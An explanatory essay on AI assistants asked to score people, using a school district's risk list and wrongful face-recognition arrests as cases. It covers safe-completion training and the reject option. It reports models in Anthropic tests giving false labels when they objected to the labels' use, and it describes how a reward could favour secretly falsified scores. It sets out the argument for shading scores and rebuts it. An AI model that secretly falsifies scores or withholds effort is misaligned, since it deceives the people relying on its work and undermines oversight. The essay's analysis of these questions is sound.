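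A recent lawsuit shows how a written rule can help the person harmed. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face-recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In his complaint, Osorio points out that the department's own policy treats matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and refused at this stage to apply qualified immunity, a doctrine that often protects officials from being sued personally.

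The constitutional rule would apply even if Florence had no policy, so the policy is supporting evidence for the claim, not its basis. Having a policy may not protect a department, either. Burt (2026) writes that liability in a similar suit against police in Reno, Nevada, depends on training (*Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*).

Lawsuits can also produce stronger rules. Detroit paid $300,000 to settle with Robert Williams, one of the people its police had wrongly arrested, and agreed that officers must collect independent evidence before they seek a warrant for someone the software has identified. This requirement is a check because it applies before the arrest.

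But nobody can enforce a limit on a use they don't know about. When The Washington Post published its investigation, only seven states had a law explicitly requiring police to disclose that they had used face recognition. Gatlin's lawyer learned that police had used it in his case only because the police report mentioned it. She then had to research how the technology worked, and later asked who was enforcing the rules on its use.

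An intended-use statement can also let a developer avoid blame with little effort. The developer could print "not for police use" on every list, keep selling to a district that it knows sends lists to the police, and point to the statement when something goes wrong. The FTC's case against Spokeo is good precedent for rejecting that excuse. A developer that sets such a limit should be prepared to close the accounts of customers who violate it.

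The most useful addition to the specimen statement for the district's pupils would be a requirement that the school tell families about the list and record everyone who opens it. If the superintendent then sent the list to the police, a parent could find out and use the statement to show that the superintendent knew the list was meant only for counsellors.

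## How an assistant can act on a concern without falsifying the score

An assistant that is worried about the district's list has several options besides producing it or refusing. The table lists six responses, ordered from least to most interference with the district's plan.

| Response | Cost to the district | What it protects | Effect of a lie about the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give scores and state their uncertainty and limits | A minute's reading | Pupils whom staff might otherwise treat as certain cases | None, since the limits are the same for any use |
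| Ask what the result is for | A short delay | Pupils in districts that answer honestly or give up | Defeats it, unless the file contradicts the answer |
| Predict need for help instead of danger | Time to agree on a new target | Pupils who look threatening on paper | Weakens it, since the police still get names |
| Give criteria or group-level results | Staff time to find the individuals | Pupils' names | Little, though the district can apply criteria itself |
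| Decline part of the task | Work to fill the gap | Whatever depends on the missing part, such as home addresses | Defeats it if the lie makes that part look harmless |
| Decline all of it and say so | The whole task, or a search for another tool | Everyone in the file, unless another tool does the job | Defeats it, since the assistant sees no reason to refuse |

Asking a question and refusing both depend on what the assistant believes about the district. Stating a score's limits and reporting results by group work much the same whoever receives them, so they are useful when the assistant can't check the district's answer. But group results hide students' identities only if the groups are large. If a report says that half of a class of four is at risk, people at the school will guess which two students are meant.

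The assistant also has to disclose any change it makes, because a district will misread a need score if it thinks the score measures danger. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells a model that can't fulfil an instruction to say so explicitly and then attempt the rest. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

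### The list for counsellors

Suppose the system prompt says that the tool serves the district's wellbeing team, and nothing in the file suggests otherwise. The assistant could begin with the limits:

> I can estimate each pupil's chance of a psychiatric referral or emergency admission by the end of January. Nobody has tested these estimates on your pupils. I expect about six in seven flags to be false, and the list will miss some pupils who need help.

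It could ask about the use in the same message:

> Who will see the names, and can a family say no to what happens next?

The district answers that counsellors will invite each pupil to an optional conversation. The assistant can then suggest a target that suits invitations:

> It may help more to estimate which pupils will need support but aren't getting any. Those who already see a therapist would move down the list. Shall I do that?

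Criteria can supplement this list instead of replacing it:

> In your records, a sudden drop in attendance is a better warning sign than low attendance. Teachers could use that to suggest pupils the list has missed.

Suppose the district also asked for a column predicting which pupils will become violent. The assistant might decline that part:

> I've left out the violence column because you don't need it for the invitations and it could do harm if someone else got the list. I can add it if the counsellors have a use for it.

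The assistant has no good reason to decline the whole task. Refusing would protect nobody from coercion, and the counsellors might never find the 160 pupils in crisis whom the list would have flagged.

### The list for the police

Now suppose the district's message still mentions only wellbeing, but the folder contains a program that sends each flagged pupil's name and address to a police dispatcher. The warning about false flags is still true, but the program doesn't pass it on, so officers won't see it. The assistant has a better reason to ask its question, and should mention what it found:

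> The export program sends this list to the police dispatcher. Is that intended? If so, what will officers do when they receive a name?

This gives the district a chance to explain that the program belongs to an old crossing-guard scheme. Here, the district replies that officers will visit every home. The assistant could propose a different target, but a need score would protect nobody if the police simply visited the neediest pupils, so the recipient has to change too:

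> I could estimate which pupils most need a counsellor, if the list goes to your counselling team and not to the dispatcher.

If the district won't agree to that, the assistant can still offer something without names:

> I can show which schools and year groups have the most pupils in difficulty, so that you can send counsellors there.

It can also separate the parts of the job that it is willing to do from the part it isn't:

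> I'll do that analysis and help you write instructions for staff who think a child is in immediate danger. I won't produce names or addresses for the dispatcher.

If the district rejects all this and insists on the names, the assistant can decline:

> I'm not going to score these pupils. Most of the visits would go to children who aren't in crisis, and no family could refuse one. I haven't scored anyone or changed your files.

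The last sentence ensures that nobody at the district mistakes a half-finished file for a completed one. Even if the assistant declines, it should still mention an emergency. If a nurse's note describes a pupil's plan for suicide, the assistant should point it out immediately and urge the district to get the pupil help.

The district could delete the export program, start a new conversation and promise that only counsellors will see the names. The assistant would then probably produce the list. The sequence is therefore much better at stopping careless or undecided districts than determined ones.

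### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply fully or refuse. In August 2025 it described a new method called safe completions, which judges the reply instead of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) uses a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance to illustrate the problem with judging the request. An older model, o3, answered in detail when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when slightly blunter wording asked for the same information. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the new method, withheld the figures, explained why, and offered safer help, such as a checklist of specifications to request from a supplier.

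In the first stage of training, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer without the dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, other models mark each reply for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both from 0 to 1, and the two marks determine the reward:

reward = h × s

For example, using invented marks, a detailed but plainly unsafe reply might earn 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with useful alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. This scoring therefore rewards the model for finding something it can safely offer.

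OpenAI compared two pairs of models. One pair differed only in safety training, while the other, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differed in many other ways too. Outside reviewers who did not see OpenAI's safety policy judged the models' replies to 2,000 real prompts on illicit behaviour.

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: replies judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched pair: judged the more helpful reply | 30% | 53% |
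| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: replies judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged the more helpful reply | 32% | 56% |

In the matched pair, the new method mainly improved helpfulness. The remaining mistakes also became milder. A third fewer replies were rated clearly unsafe in the matched pair, and GPT-5 Thinking gave half as many such replies as o3. But in automated grading of a larger set of prompts, the new method did slightly worse in the matched pair on openly malicious requests about illicit activity.

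It's unclear how well these results apply to scoring people. The prompts covered subjects such as crime, hate speech and private data, and Yuan and colleagues report no separate results for requests to rate someone. Safe completion also works best when removing detail makes an answer safer, as it does for instructions on explosives, but a vaguer crisis list could send the police to even more of the wrong homes. The nearest equivalent to safe completion for scores is a group-level result or a list of criteria.

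The reward could also encourage false scores. If the assistant quietly gave every pupil a low score, the reply might look both helpful and safe to a grader that couldn't check the scores. A developer training a model on scoring tasks this way would also need to grade accuracy and give no credit for a false score, even if the motive was kind.

OpenAI has since extended the approach in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure of how models handle difficult prompts. It includes separate tests for users under 18 and for agents, and the agent tests count the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats.

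Yuan and colleagues' policy still calls for outright refusal when a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained the model to apply a stricter boundary to users flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to keep a model's existing refusals but make them more explanatory and constructive.

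More refusals don't necessarily make a model safer, either, because a model can refuse often and still comply with harmful requests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 40.7% and a harmful compliance rate of 11.7% for Airavata, compared with 0.8% and 0.16% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Both are small models.

### The reject option

An assistant that declines to score someone needs a way to record that, but a program that expects a number may not provide one. Engineers designing machines to read characters faced a similar problem in the 1950s. In a 1957 paper, C. K. Chow described a system with one channel for each character and another for rejection, so that the machine didn't have to guess when a character was smudged. VisionBib's bibliography *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues* credits the paper with introducing rejection to classification.

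Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for rejecting and how errors fall as rejections rise. A simple version follows from comparing costs. Let c be the chance that the machine's best answer is right, E the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of giving none, and suppose that a right answer costs nothing. Answering then costs (1 − c) × E on average, so the machine should reject when

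(1 − c) × E > R

which rearranges to

c < 1 − R/E

If misreading a postcode costs ten times as much as passing the envelope to a clerk, the machine should pass the envelope to a clerk whenever its estimated probability of reading the postcode correctly is below 90%. This rule needs good probability estimates. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when those estimates are badly wrong, which is a concern for models that rank people well but misjudge their risk.

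If the district copied this rule for handling uncertainty, the assistant would withhold its most uncertain predictions and so hide the pupils whom the counsellors most wanted to find. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome is highest at a probability of 50%. A pupil with a 2% risk has an entropy of about 0.14 bits, compared with 0.58 for a pupil at 14% and 1 for a pupil at 50%.

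Withholding uncertain predictions can also be unfair. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that doing so can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. Sargeant and colleagues discuss loan applicants from groups with sparse credit records. A loan officer would more often have to decide their cases without a prediction, so they would wait longer and get less consistent decisions. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that showing the prediction with a warning is safer under British discrimination law than withholding it, though they aren't sure this leads to better decisions.

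The reject option is still useful to an assistant that objects to a use, because it provides an output that means "no answer". Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, write this output as ∅, a symbol that can't be confused with any prediction. In a district's database, a reply could look like this:

`{"pupil": 4471, "risk": null, "status": "declined", "reason": "use"}`

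The reason for a blank score matters, because "declined over use" and "too little data" call for different responses from the district. The program also must not turn "null" into 0, which would make the pupil appear to be the safest in the school. If the assistant objects to the police list, it should decline the whole batch. If it left blanks only beside the pupils it most wanted to protect, the police could use the blanks to identify those pupils and visit them.

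Hendrickx and colleagues also describe a design in which a separate filter decides whether a case reaches the predictor. They say this makes clear why the system did or didn't give a prediction. In an integrated design, one model learns both to filter and to predict, and the two tasks affect each other during training. The separate filter is better for concerns about use, because the assistant can consider the police when it decides whether to score the file, then leave them out of its reading of each pupil's record.

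### Why the score itself has to be honest

An assistant may refuse to score people because it is concerned about how the scores will be used, but it must not secretly change the scores. If it estimates a pupil's risk at 14%, it can report 14% or decline to report anything, but it can't report 3% out of dislike for the police. For the same reason, it must not do deliberately careless work, which the district would take for its best effort.

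The assistant can still make changes openly. It can recommend a much higher threshold for police visits than for counselling, or score need instead of danger, as long as the district knows. A district that disagrees can argue with the change or go elsewhere. If the change is secret, the district and any counsellor who later inherits the file will rely on a number that the district would have rejected.

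*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models in Anthropic's tests gave false labels when they objected to how the labels would be used. The developers' documents prohibit this. Claude's constitution, which the paper quotes, rules out "secretly withholding full effort" on a task but lets Claude raise concerns first or decline to continue. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, so that the user can see any shift.

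### Exam markers who knew the stakes

New York's Regents exams show what can happen when well-meaning teachers mark with the consequences in mind. For most of the 2000s, teachers marked the exams of pupils at their own schools. Pupils needed at least 65 out of 100 in five core subjects to get the standard diploma, though for some earlier year groups 55 was enough for a lesser one.

*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, found far more marks than expected at or just above these cutoffs and far fewer just below. Andrews (2016) reports that pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Dee and colleagues estimate that from 2004 to 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the core-subject marks that would have fallen just short, or about 6% of all the tests.

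The teachers don't seem to have raised marks for their own benefit. Dee and colleagues found that neither school ratings nor performance pay could explain the pattern, and concluded that an important motive was "altruism", a wish to spare pupils the consequences of failing. When a teacher pushed a pupil's mark over the cutoff, the pupil's chance of graduating rose by 16.7 percentage points.

But the same help reduced a pupil's chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points. Dee and colleagues think these pupils moved on without a solid grasp of the basics. Raising a 62 to a 65 hid the problem from teachers who might otherwise have had the pupil repeat the material. Schools also varied, with some inflating about 24% of the marks that would have just missed a cutoff and others almost 60%, so two pupils with identical answers could get different results depending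 on their school.

The state ended the practice without asking teachers to care less. Its rules had required schools to re-mark maths and science exams that scored from 60 to 64, which gave teachers an easy opportunity to add points. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking exams just below the cutoffs, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools mark the exams at central sites, and the manipulation disappeared.

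A developer could apply the second reform by splitting the work between two copies of a model. One would read the district's whole request and decide whether to score the pupils. The other would receive only the records, including the nurse's notes, and a precise target, such as a psychiatric referral by January among pupils who get no help. It wouldn't be told whether counsellors or police would use the scores. The first copy would have to choose the target carefully, since Zhang and Coston's models often needed information about the planned decision to predict the right outcome.

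### The case for shading a score, and the reply

Suppose a government plans to round up a minority and asks an assistant to score how likely each resident is to belong to it. If the assistant refuses, an official will use another model that complies, but if it gives everyone a low score, the police may not round anyone up. Most of us admire people who lied to such officials to protect their neighbours, and few think a clerk should have kept accurate lists for them for the sake of accuracy.

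A milder argument for the same conclusion, based on the exam evidence, is that honest scores can make an unfair system work more efficiently. In an earlier version of their study, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) estimated that the graduation gap between Black and white pupils would have been about 5% larger without the inflated marks. The published version cites a study of Romania, where cameras in exam rooms reduced cheating but left fewer poor students able to go to college.

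A clerk who openly refused might have been shot, so lying was often the only way to resist. An assistant, however, can refuse without danger to itself. The clerk also usually knew what the list was for and who was on it, while an assistant often has to guess, and it repeats the guess for everyone who sends a similar request.

In the earlier example, the assistant suspected 125 of 1,000 districts of planning to give their lists to the police, and was right about 30. Suppose it gave pupils in all 125 districts falsely low scores, so that nobody was flagged. In the 30 districts, about 29,400 pupils who were fine would be spared a police visit. In the other 95, counsellors would never hear about roughly 15,200 pupils in crisis, and would believe they had checked. If the assistant refused openly, the police would get no list from it either, and the 95 districts would know to look for help elsewhere.

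Secretly lowering risk scores would also hurt people whose low scores are accurate. A low score can help a tenant or a defendant only if the person reading it believes it. Once landlords and judges learn that an assistant lowers scores out of sympathy, they will discount every low score it gives.

A false score might still save a life. If the secret police would respond to a refusal by getting an accurate list from another model, a convincing lie might protect people whom the refusal would not. A developer that forbids secretly falsifying scores gives up that protection because it has no reliable way to train a model to lie to the secret police but never to a school counsellor it has misjudged.
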